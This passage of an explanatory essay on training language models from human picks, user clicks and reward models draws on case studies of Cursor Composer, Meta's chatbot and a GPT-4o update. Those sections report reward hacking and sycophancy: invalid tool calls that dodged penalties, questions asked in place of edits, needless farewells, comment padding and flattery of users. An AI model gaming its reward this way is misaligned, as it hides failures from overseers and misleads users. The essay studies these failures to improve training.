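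Language models seem to have stronger preferences of this kind. Four of the five that judged the same 30 pairs chose the formatted response 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human choices between long answers to questions, includes 419 cases in which GPT-4o disagreed with people. In 248 of them, it chose a longer answer over the concise one people preferred. These judges were general models following instructions, so a reward model trained on human picks may behave differently. But if a policy's answers grow much longer during training, the raters' preference for longer answers may be only part of the cause.

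A weak preference can still matter over many rounds. The 52.6% for bold text corresponds to a difference in value of 0.1 under the Luce rule. In the earlier example, a difference of that size made one response 148 times as likely as another after 50 rounds.

### When does a flaw spread?

In all these cases, raters cannot see or check something that matters, and something about the flawed response appeals to them. Sometimes the flaw itself is appealing, as with flattery or an invented statistic. The policy also has to produce the flawed response before anyone can choose it.

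Training on raters' choices can spread a flaw even when the flaw lowers a response's average value. Suppose a rare flaw makes a response more pleasant, so that raters who miss the flaw value the response at 0.5, while raters who notice it value the response at −3.5. All other responses have a value of 0. The flawed response's average value is negative if more than 12.5% of raters notice the flaw. But if raters pick among four responses under the Luce rule, the flaw spreads unless at least about 30% notice it.

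As with the jokes that divided raters, those who dislike the flawed response can only pick another one, while those who miss the flaw pick the flawed response 35% of the time. About 21% of raters have to notice the flaw before the response loses its advantage when there are two responses to choose from, and about 40% when there are very many. A reward model trained on the same raters' choices between two responses would also score the flawed response above the others until about 21% of raters noticed the flaw.

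Even a rare flaw can appear among the choices if there are enough prompts. If one response in 1,000 contains a trick, only about 0.4% of groups of four will include it, but that is still about 40 groups in 10,000 prompts. The trick can also develop during training. Williams and colleagues began with a safety-trained model that rarely gave harmful replies, yet strongly harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. They suspect that training responded to small differences among harmless replies. A developer who finds no serious manipulation in the first samples therefore can't assume that none will emerge later.

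### Do several answers expose an error?

Seeing several responses together can help a rater catch an error they would miss in a single response. If three explanations give the same date and a fourth gives a different one, at least one of them is wrong, and the rater knows to look up the date.

Comparisons also help experts recognise quality that is hard to describe. In *JudgmentBench*, practising lawyers judged documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. Direct comparisons of two documents matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, while scores from detailed checklists matched it 54.2% of the time and took more than twice as long to collect. But length was correlated with intended quality in these documents, so the lawyers may have relied partly on length.

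A comparison can also make an honest response look worse. If one sales pitch names a material and the other doesn't, the first seems more informative, even if the policy made the material up. The second pitch might not seem to lack anything if it were read alone. A buyer with the product description could see the mistake at once, but a buyer without it would tend to prefer the pitch with the invented material. None of the four training studies compared single judgements with side-by-side ones on the same flawed responses, so it isn't clear which effect is usually stronger.

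Disagreement among the responses doesn't show which of them is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a rater who can't check them sides with the majority of four responses, choosing at random in a tie. The chosen response is right 97% of the time if the policy is right 90% of the time, but 35% of the time if the policy is right 40% of the time. Choosing this way reinforces whichever answer the policy already tended to give.

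If all the responses share an error, comparing them doesn't help. A policy that gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time will give it in all four samples 66% of the time. The rater can choose only among versions of the same mistake, and the clearest or most confident one wins. Over several rounds, the policy could become more persuasive on such questions without becoming more accurate, much like the policies Wen and colleagues tested. More raters or more samples from the same policy would do little to prevent this. The rater needs outside information, such as a source to check, or at least one response from a person or another model that doesn't make the same mistake.

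## What happened when products were trained on their users' choices?

Three companies have published accounts of training products on their own users' reactions. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published two. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes Composer, an agent that carries out whole coding requests. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that Meta trained using the hearts people left on its messages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

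| Product | Signal from users | Scale | Learned reward model? | Gain | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab (2025) | Accepting or rejecting a suggestion | Over 400 million requests a day | No | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher accept rate | None reported |
| Cursor Composer (2026) | Reactions to the agent's work, such as keeping an edit | Billions of tokens per update | None described | 2.28% more edits kept, 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups | Broken tool calls, questions in place of edits |
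| Meta's chatbot (2025) | A heart on a message | 1 million training examples | Yes | 28% more hearts | Less helpful and less safe responses, needless farewells |
| GPT-4o update (April 2025) | Thumbs up or down | 500 million weekly ChatGPT users | Not disclosed | Test users liked it | Sycophancy |

The companies measured the gains for Composer, Meta's chatbot and GPT-4o in A/B tests, giving randomly chosen users a new version and comparing their behaviour with that of users of another version.

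### Clicks instead of picks

None of these training signals came from users choosing the best of several responses. Tab's users accept or reject a single suggestion, and chatbot users press a heart or a thumb or, far more often, nothing. Such feedback has one clear advantage over a forced pick, because users can reject a bad response even when there is no better one.

The drawback is that a click depends on the situation as well as the response. Hearts on Meta's chatbot often came at the end of a friendly conversation. Someone who has just written "thank you" might put a heart on almost any polite reply, while someone asking about a tax deadline might not think to. If one person chose among four replies to the same message, the mood and topic would be the same for all four and would cancel out.

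Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn without such comparisons. They took a dataset in which people had compared two responses to each prompt, kept one response from each pair at random, and labelled it accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single responses was only 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the pairs. But because they chose the responses at random, the labels were unrelated to the prompts, and pleasant conversations had no more accepted responses than unpleasant ones. The test therefore didn't address the problem that real hearts cluster in certain kinds of conversation.

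Rare clicks also carry little information. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages got a heart, so the presence or absence of a heart carries at most 0.011 bits per message on average. At that rate, about 175 messages match the 2 bits from a single pick among four. Each decision to accept or reject a Tab suggestion carries much more, up to 0.81 bits if users accept a quarter of the suggestions they see.

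The N-fold limit on picks doesn't apply to a reward for single clicks. With such a reward, how far the policy moves depends on the size of the training steps and any KL penalty.

### Cursor Tab and the 25% threshold

Tab runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

A developer could train a second model to predict whether the user will accept a suggestion. According to Jackson and colleagues, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that the rival product GitHub Copilot used such a model as a filter. The filter scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15%. The Cursor team preferred to change the suggestion model itself, using a policy gradient, the same kind of update as in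 the earlier example where the pick itself was the reward.

Suppose the model should make a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The developer can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making the suggestion is

$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The policy that maximises this reward stays silent in the second case, although no part of the system outputs an estimate of p. For any other threshold c, rewards of 1 − c and −c have the same effect. (The earlier update for a pick among four had the same weights only by coincidence.)

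The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. If users had accepted 30% of suggestions before, for example, the number they didn't accept would have fallen by about 30%.

With the simple reward, a closing bracket that users accept 95% of the time earns 0.70 on average, while a whole function that they accept 35% of the time earns only 0.10, even though the function may save far more work. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and takes the size of the suggestion into account. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes the same problem with Copilot. GitHub originally designed Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour many short, simple suggestions.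 It later began to also count the characters that users accept and keep. But rewarding longer suggestions has its own risks, and an early version trained with reinforcement learning padded its code with too many comments.

To keep its data on-policy, Cursor released each new version to users, collected their reactions and trained again. Each cycle took one and a half to two hours. Users still can't accept a suggestion they never see, so if the model starts making too few suggestions in some situation, only the occasional random suggestion can reveal the mistake.

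### Composer's broken tool calls

Cursor applied the same approach to Composer because a simulated programming environment imitates a computer far better than it imitates the user. The company collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, and tests the updated model on its own benchmarks before release. The cycle takes about five hours.

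Composer often has to make tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command. The training pipeline at first discarded every example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those tasks never produced a negative reward.

This can happen even though the discarded examples have no direct effect on training. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. An honest attempt then averages −0.6, so training makes attempts less likely. Because probabilities sum to one, the broken call, which training never pushes down, becomes more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

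Fine-tuning only on the chosen responses would not have created this incentive, because broken calls would have been left out of the training set and the model would have made fewer of them. The trick works only if failures are penalized and the model can avoid the penalty by doing something else.

Composer also began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some of these questions were useful, since vague requests need clarifying. But because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became worse than editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

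Tab can similarly avoid a penalty by showing nothing, which earns a reward of 0. This is intended, because the programmer can go on typing, whereas a Composer user is still waiting for the work they requested.

### The rules that turn behaviour into data

A filtering rule explains the broken tool calls, because it removed the evidence of them before training. Users did not misjudge the calls, and Cursor describes no reward model that could have overrated them. A policy trained on product data can therefore exploit the rules that decide which behaviour counts and how it is scored, as well as errors by raters and reward models.

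Han and colleagues labelled every message without a heart reaction as a negative example, although most satisfied users don't react at all. Their reward model gave low scores to valid refusals of harmful requests, because users rarely react positively to a refusal. Filtering such examples out of the data helped only slightly.

In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot teams count accepted characters that are still in place after 30 seconds or five minutes. A user who finds a bug the next morning and deletes the code is still counted as satisfied.

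The interface can also affect the data. In Copilot, a suggestion the user had ignored could reappear in a different visual form. When the team prevented this without changing the model, users dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions. Training on dismissals would have penalized the policy for the editor's repetition. Users also dismissed 1.7% of the suggestions displayed as grey text in the line, compared with 5.3% of those displayed in other ways, although the content differed too. If the reward penalized dismissals, a policy might learn to write the kinds of edits that the editor displays least intrusively.

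A developer who asks labelers to pick among N responses also has such rules, but far fewer, because the labeler sees a fixed set of responses and must answer exactly once.

### Hearts and farewells at Meta

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were correlated with users returning. When the share of a new user's messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% higher for thumbs up.

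The team trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples, raising the share of hearts to 10% so that there would be enough to learn from. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. For each prompt, the Llama model sampled four responses and learned from the one that a reward model ranked highest. The team compared three versions that differed only in the weight of the heart score.

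| Weight of the heart score | Hearts, compared with baseline | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The heart counts come from live tests with at least a million prompts per version. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on hired annotators' comparisons, so its decline shows that what earned hearts conflicted with what annotators preferred.

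With the highest weight, the chatbot overused phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. Both versions trained for hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The farewells were the most visible trick but probably accounted for only a small part of the gain. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. If the same ratio held for the added farewells, they would account for only about two of the 28 percentage points. The chatbot's tone also became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, so the tone probably contributed more.

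The farewells also show how a reward model can wrongly interpret real choices. People leaving a pleasant conversation tend to give a heart to the last message, which often contains a goodbye, though the heart may be for the whole conversation. The reward model learned that goodbyes earn hearts, and the policy began to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. Direct training on fresh hearts would have corrected some of this, because a person interrupted by a farewell has little reason to reward it, but it would not have corrected the preference for cheerfulness, which users really had.

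Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. None of those versions had trained on the score, so none could have learned to exploit it. For the two versions that did train on it, the score rose by 18% and 33%, while hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The score correctly predicted an increase both times but overestimated its size. By contrast, *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) concludes from live tests of a recommendation system that a higher reward-model score does not necessarily produce a measurable gain in engagement.

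### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing its update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." It does not say whether it trained a reward model on the thumbs. But it describes scoring responses that the model writes during training, which no user has seen, so it probably used some kind of learned predictor.

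A new signal can have this effect without carrying the most weight. Suppose the primary signal scores flattering responses 0.3 lower than plain ones on average, and users' thumbs ratings score them 0.5 higher. If the thumbs ratings make up 30% of the total, flattering responses score 0.06 lower overall and become rarer. At 45%, they score 0.06 higher and become more common, even though the primary signal still has the greater weight and still scores them 0.3 lower.

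OpenAI's checks before release included an A/B test of the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, report that users who tried it preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something was off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter, and it sided with the users.

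The A/B test was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses shown side by side, and how much people used the product. If people like flattery when they rate responses during training, they will like it in the test too. Ziegler and colleagues had warned of the same problem in their own evaluation.

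The thumbs data can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI went back to a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, included when he called recent updates too sycophantic. The thumbs data may have strengthened a tendency that was already there. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's own teams blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked.

Users' preferences also continued to influence the product in another way. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It validated people less, and outside psychiatrists found it safer, but some users complained that it was cold. By October the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and OpenAI was letting customers choose a friendlier personality. A company that watches its usage figures can respond to this kind of pressure by hand, without a reward signal.

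### Do real users make hacks harder to get away with?

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and will notice the cheating, so each attempted hack is in effect a bug report.

Cursor's own two examples support this argument only in part. Users presumably minded the broken tool calls, but the pipeline discarded their reactions. In the second example, the reward did not penalize the missing edits. Cursor's staff found that problem by monitoring, and they had to repair the rules in both cases. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, and that assumption fails when a model finds a way to hack the reward.

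Simulated training isn't automatically safer. Cursor trained a later model, Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many synthetic coding tasks as its predecessor, and reports that this also led to unexpected reward hacking. In one type of task, the model rebuilds a deleted feature, and automatic tests determine the reward.

At Meta, the version with the most farewells also earned the most hearts, so the hearts did not expose the problem. The heart button gives an annoyed user no way to object. With GPT-4o, the thumbs ratings and the A/B test both favoured the update, but users then complained loudly in public, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. Real users can therefore expose a flaw that the company's own measures of their behaviour have missed.

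The claim is more plausible for code, because broken code tends to fail soon and in front of the person who accepted it. By contrast, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found that users of the chatbot Claude gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to give them false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values.

In 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, *Who's in Charge?* reports moderate or severe potential of this kind in about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Conversations most often distorted someone's view of reality through sycophantic agreement. Some people had visibly acted on a distorted belief, and most of them still held it, so they would not have reported a problem. The technology news site The Decoder notes that the higher ratings reversed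 in some cases, so a later rating can sometimes correct an earlier one. These are correlations in ordinary use, and people in emotional conversations may just rate responses more often. But a policy trained on those ratings would have received a higher reward for the riskier conversations.

Even programmers' clicks don't reveal every defect. While developing the Copilot model of 2026, Microsoft tested two candidates on live users and saw no significant decline in any of its main measures. Its own testers then found that the candidates made suggestions too often, duplicated code and inserted lines in the wrong place. The live tests may have missed these problems partly because their results were noisy. In the test of the version Microsoft later chose, dismissals rose by 16%, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points, so the test couldn't rule out a rise of a third.

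Microsoft rewarded this model based on a language model's judgment of each suggestion, rather than directly for clicks. The team revised the judge's instructions 24 times so that its judgments better matched users' recorded reactions. Some versions of the model still exploited the reward. When the team added a bonus for responses with several edits, these versions earned it by adding trivial comments.

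Training on clicks can also go well when a later action, such as a purchase, is available as a check. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests search queries on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and updates its policy daily with clicks as the reward. In a ten-day test, the daily updates raised the click rate, as expected. A separate thirty-day test of the whole system found 10.3% more orders and 3.7% more users returning within a week. A purchase is stronger evidence than a click that a suggestion was useful, but the test does not show how much of these gains came from the daily updates.

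## How can human picks and a reward model be combined?

Developers can combine human picks with a reward model by using the picks where the reward model is weakest. Most ways of doing this reduce reward-model error, but only audits by better-informed raters substantially reduce rater error.

### Fresh picks and a refitted reward model

In the most established design, which Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries, people keep picking among the current policy's responses, and the developer keeps retraining the reward model on their picks.

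*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared several schedules for collecting choices and training a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated the person by choosing between two responses to each prompt. The offline schedule collected every choice on the starting policy's responses before any training. A periodic schedule refitted the reward model being trained after every 25,600 choices, and an online schedule updated both that model and the policy after every 64. The best version, which was online and also selected which responses to compare, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training with 200,000. The team extrapolates that the reduction would reach 1,000-fold at a million choices.

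Updating the policy online without a reward model did somewhat better than the offline schedule but was not competitive with online training that used one. The same simulated person made the training choices and judged the results, so the experiment can't show whether any schedule reduces rater error.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) followed much smaller models through four rounds, with 1,000 new simulated comparisons in each. With the first reward model, true quality (as scored by the simulated judge) collapsed once the policy had drifted about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it no longer collapsed. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because that gave it more data. But even a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons held up much better than the first. The gains shrank after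 three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

Restarting each round from the original policy was the safest choice. When training instead continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had already overoptimised often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

This cycle reduces reward-model error but leaves rater error untouched.

The rounds follow the schedule of the companies that supply the labelers. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000 that delivers data in six weekly batches. The first weeks go largely to calibrating the instructions, and developers discard more of the data from those weeks than from later ones. They hope the model will improve by the fourth or fifth week. Meta collected the data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

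### A shortlist for the person

A reward model can also reduce the number of responses a person has to read. For example, the policy might generate 64 responses, and the person would choose among the four that the reward model scored highest.

The earlier model of noisy picks gives a rough estimate of the gain. Suppose the reward model and the person each judge quality with independent noise as large as the real differences (σ = 1). If the person picks from four unfiltered responses, the chosen response is on average 0.73 standard deviations better than the mean. The response that the reward model scores highest out of 64 averages 1.66. If the person picks from the reward model's top four, the average rises to about 1.80. Most of the gain comes from starting with 64 responses instead of four, and the person's pick adds a little more.

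The person is more valuable when the reward model makes errors that anyone could spot. The table shows what happens with 10,000 samples in the earlier example, which has one garbled response and one persuasive mistake in every 10,000.

| Who chooses | Garbled text wins | Persuasive mistake wins |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 63% | 23% |
| Person, from the reward model's top four | 2% | 62% |
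| Person, after reading all 10,000 | 0% | 63% |

The shortlist removes nearly all the reward-model error, and the person has to read only four responses. But the person sees the persuasive mistake far more often than they would with four random samples, where it wins only 0.04% of the time. The limit on how much likelier a response can become now depends on the 10,000 responses sampled, not the four that the person reads.

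A shortlist also leaves out good responses that the reward model underrates. If a developer retrains the reward model on the picks, the training data won't include examples of those errors. Adding one or two random responses to each shortlist would expose some of them.

There is little direct evidence on this design. Asghari and colleagues sampled 16 responses and showed only two, but they chose the two most informative for training the reward model, which were not necessarily the best.

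### Sending people the disputed cases

Developers can estimate how useful a new pick would be by training several reward models on the same existing picks, each from a different random starting point. A new pick should help where the models disagree, but where they agree, the existing picks are probably enough.

Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small scoring networks to one large network and showed the simulated person the two responses on which the small networks' predictions varied most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

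*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) also used disagreement to choose prompts. The policy generated 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model in the group voted for the response it scored highest. An outside judge labelled the prompts with widely split votes, and the group's average prediction supplied the labels for the rest. The policy was trained on both kinds of label with DPO, but the reward models were trained only on the judge's labels, to avoid training them on their own predictions.

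After 31,500 judgements, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way reached a length-adjusted win rate of 15.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by a language model. Ordinary repeated DPO reached 12.9% after 64,000. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method reached 44.4% after 18,300 judgements, while repeated DPO reached 40.5% after 38,400. An earlier ensemble method without this routing also reached 44.4% with Llama, but took 27,300 judgements. In all three paired runs with a smaller Llama model, sending the same share of prompts to the judge at random worked less well than this routing.

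The outside judge can also be an AI system. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, sent uncertain pairs to a strong language model and got better results than from sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) mentions a method that needs no outside judge, in which the developer lowers the reward during training for responses on which the reward models disagree.

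The savings may well not carry over to people. The judge in *AERO* was a reward model whose choices were always consistent. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used crowdsourced human labels on simulated control tasks, and choosing comparisons by disagreement apparently did no better there than choosing them at random. Reward models may score an answer full of jokes differently because people disagree about it, and more picks would not settle that. Singhal and colleagues drop pairs whose two answers get nearly equal scores from the individual reward models, but because their judge was consistent, they could not test how well this works on differences in taste.

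Disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the reward models make. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every reward model's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish the two cases.

Shared errors also limit what a group of reward models is worth. If the errors of J reward models have an average correlation ρ, the group is as precise as

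$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Afrin and Shihab found that four real reward models were worth only about 1.5, which implies a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.8. They also report that an earlier study by Gleave and Irving found no advantage for disagreement over random selection with language reward models.

If raters favor confident mistakes, every reward model trained on their picks may learn the same preference. The models' scores will then agree, so those responses will never be sent to a person for review.

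### Auditing the winners

To find errors that raters share, a developer needs judgements from people with more time, expertise or tools than the raters had. These people can check a random sample of winning responses and another of ordinary responses from the same policy. Comparing the two samples shows whether picking makes a flaw more common.

Suppose auditors find a factual error in 10% of 400 winners but 6% of 400 ordinary responses. The difference is four percentage points, with a standard error of 1.9 points, so the picks are probably rewarding the error. Rare flaws are much harder to catch. If one winner in 1,000 has a security hole, an audit of 400 winners has only a 33% chance of including at least one such response.

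The closest evidence that better-informed raters help comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), whose reward model led RewardBench 2. They had the same people check preference pairs under three conditions and trained a reward model on each set of results. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks.

| What the raters had | Reward model's average score |
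|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and strict rules for checking | 74.2 |

Adding only the conversation and responses helped so little that chance could explain it, because the three sets contained different pairs and reward models trained on them before any checking already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain with tools was much larger, at 3.2 points. In a related test, labels from AI judges without human guidance added only 0.1 points.

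The same tools should help with an audit, although these raters checked pairs for training a reward model and an audit would check winners. After the audit, the developer still has to remove the flawed winners, change the raters' instructions or collect better labels for that kind of prompt. Auditors can also consistently miss certain kinds of flaws.

Liu and colleagues also used verified labels to find pairs that the reward model got wrong, then collected labels for similar pairs. Unlike disagreement within a group, this can uncover mistakes that the reward model makes with confidence.

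### West-of-N

Some methods add training pairs without collecting more human comparisons. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) trained a first reward model on half of a set of human comparisons. For each new prompt, they sampled 64 responses from the policy and used the first model to pick the best and the worst. They then trained a new reward model on an equal mix of human comparisons and these pairs.

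On Reddit summaries, the new model predicted held-out human preferences 72.5% of the time, compared with 70.9% for one trained on the same human data alone. Using the other half of the human comparisons instead gave 71.6%. Reinforcement learning with each of these models produced three policies, and GPT-4 preferred them to the starting policy in 70.9%, 69.2% and 70.6% of comparisons, respectively.

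The method works partly because the best and worst of 64 responses are easy to tell apart. If a reward model's errors are independent noise with σ = 1, it ranks two random responses correctly 75% of the time, and the best and worst of 64 about 99.9% of the time. Pace and colleagues found that the reward model got worse when they used only two responses per prompt and so labeled every pair.

A reward model's predictions could be more useful than new human judgements partly because the West-of-N pairs came from the policy itself, while the human comparisons covered responses from other models. Human picks among the policy's own responses might well have helped more. The first model also compared responses directly, which is more accurate than scoring each one separately, and the new model could learn from those more accurate comparisons.

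The calculation above fails when errors are systematic. If the first reward model scores long answers too highly, the "best" response tends to be too long and the "worst" too short, so the new pairs reinforce the mistake. In a second round, accuracy on human preferences fell to 71.5%, while GPT-4's preference for responses chosen by the reward model rose from 75.0% to 80.8%. West-of-N can reduce reward-model error on the policy's current responses, but it leaves rater error in place and may amplify the first reward model's existing errors.

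### What laboratories do

Leading laboratories publish little about how they combine these sources. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Many new teams skip human data and use AI feedback or existing reward models, because collecting picks is slow and expensive. Apart from comparing responses, laboratories now pay people mainly to write prompts and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

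Liu and colleagues give one of the more detailed public accounts of combining human picks with a reward model. Over eight rounds covering about a million pairs, people verified a small set, and AI judges labeled many more, using similar human-verified pairs as examples. Reward models and AI judges then filtered tens of millions of other pairs without further human work, and the final reward models were trained on 26 million pairs. Showing the AI judges human-verified examples improved the resulting reward model by 0.9 points over using AI labels alone.

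### A budget of 60,000 picks

Suppose a developer can afford 60,000 picks, each among four responses. The developer could fine-tune the policy on the winners, spend all the picks on one reward model before training the policy, or collect 15,000 at a time and refit the reward model after each batch. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- True quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Raters have independent noise of the same size and no shared bias.
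- Fine-tuning reproduces the distribution of winners exactly.
- Reinforcement learning takes the policy 10 nats from the reference model. For normally distributed scores, this raises the average score by √20, or 4.5 standard deviations.
- The reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with true quality if it has learned from 60,000 picks, and 0.70, 0.75 and 0.78 after 15,000, 30,000 and 45,000.
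- As the policy's average score rises by one standard deviation, this correlation falls by an amount a, which is 0.2 if the reward model goes stale quickly and 0.02 if it does so slowly. Refitting restores it.

If a stage of training starts with correlation c and raises the score by δ standard deviations, quality changes by

$$c\,\delta-\tfrac{1}{2}a\,\delta^2$$

With one reward model and a = 0.2, that is 0.8 × 4.47 − 0.1 × 20, or about 1.6.

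| Plan | Gain in quality if the reward model goes stale quickly | Gain if it goes stale slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 60,000 winners, one round | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fine-tuning on winners, four rounds of 15,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| One reward model from 60,000 picks | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Reward model refitted after each 15,000 picks | 2.9 | 3.3 |

Refitting is the safest plan here because it does clearly better when the reward model goes stale quickly and has almost no downside when it doesn't. The order in the first column resembles what Asghari and colleagues found, where online training against a reward model did best, followed by online training without one and then offline training. The second column is closer to Ziegler and colleagues' results on style tasks, where fresh picks made no visible difference.

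The figures for fine-tuning on winners are probably too favorable. In the AlpacaFarm experiment, one round of this fine-tuning made the policy worse. But four rounds move the policy at most 4.55 nats from the reference model, less than half as far as reinforcement learning does in this example, which leaves less room for unexpected changes.

The shared bias from the earlier example would grow about a quarter as much as quality under every plan, so the plan that improves quality most would also increase the bias most. Adding an audit of 200 winners would take about 3% of the budget if checking one winner carefully costs as much as ten picks.

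### Which signal suits which conditions?

The thresholds in this table are rough, because few experiments have compared these signals using real people.

| Condition | Signal it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raters judge well on average but inconsistently | Reward model | It averages out the noise of many raters |
| Raters share a blind spot | Few rounds of picks among few responses, with audits | Weak selection limits the damage, and only outside information reveals it |
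| Fewer than about 2,000 picks | Fine-tuning on winners, or an existing reward model | A new reward model may do little better than chance |
| Tens of thousands of paid picks | Reward model, refitted on fresh picks | Each pick can guide training on dozens of responses |
| A constant supply of reactions from users | Direct reward, if the reactions reflect the true goal | Judgements are cheap and always concern the current policy |
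| Light optimisation, up to a nat or two | Fine-tuning on winners | One or two rounds of picks among four are enough |
| Heavy optimisation | Refitted reward model, with people checking its top-scoring responses | People can't read enough responses, and the reward model's errors matter most at the top |
| Policy changes little, or the reward model generalises well | One reward model, trained once | Its scores stay accurate, so fresh picks add little |
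| Policy changes quickly | Fresh picks in every round | Old picks no longer cover what the policy writes |
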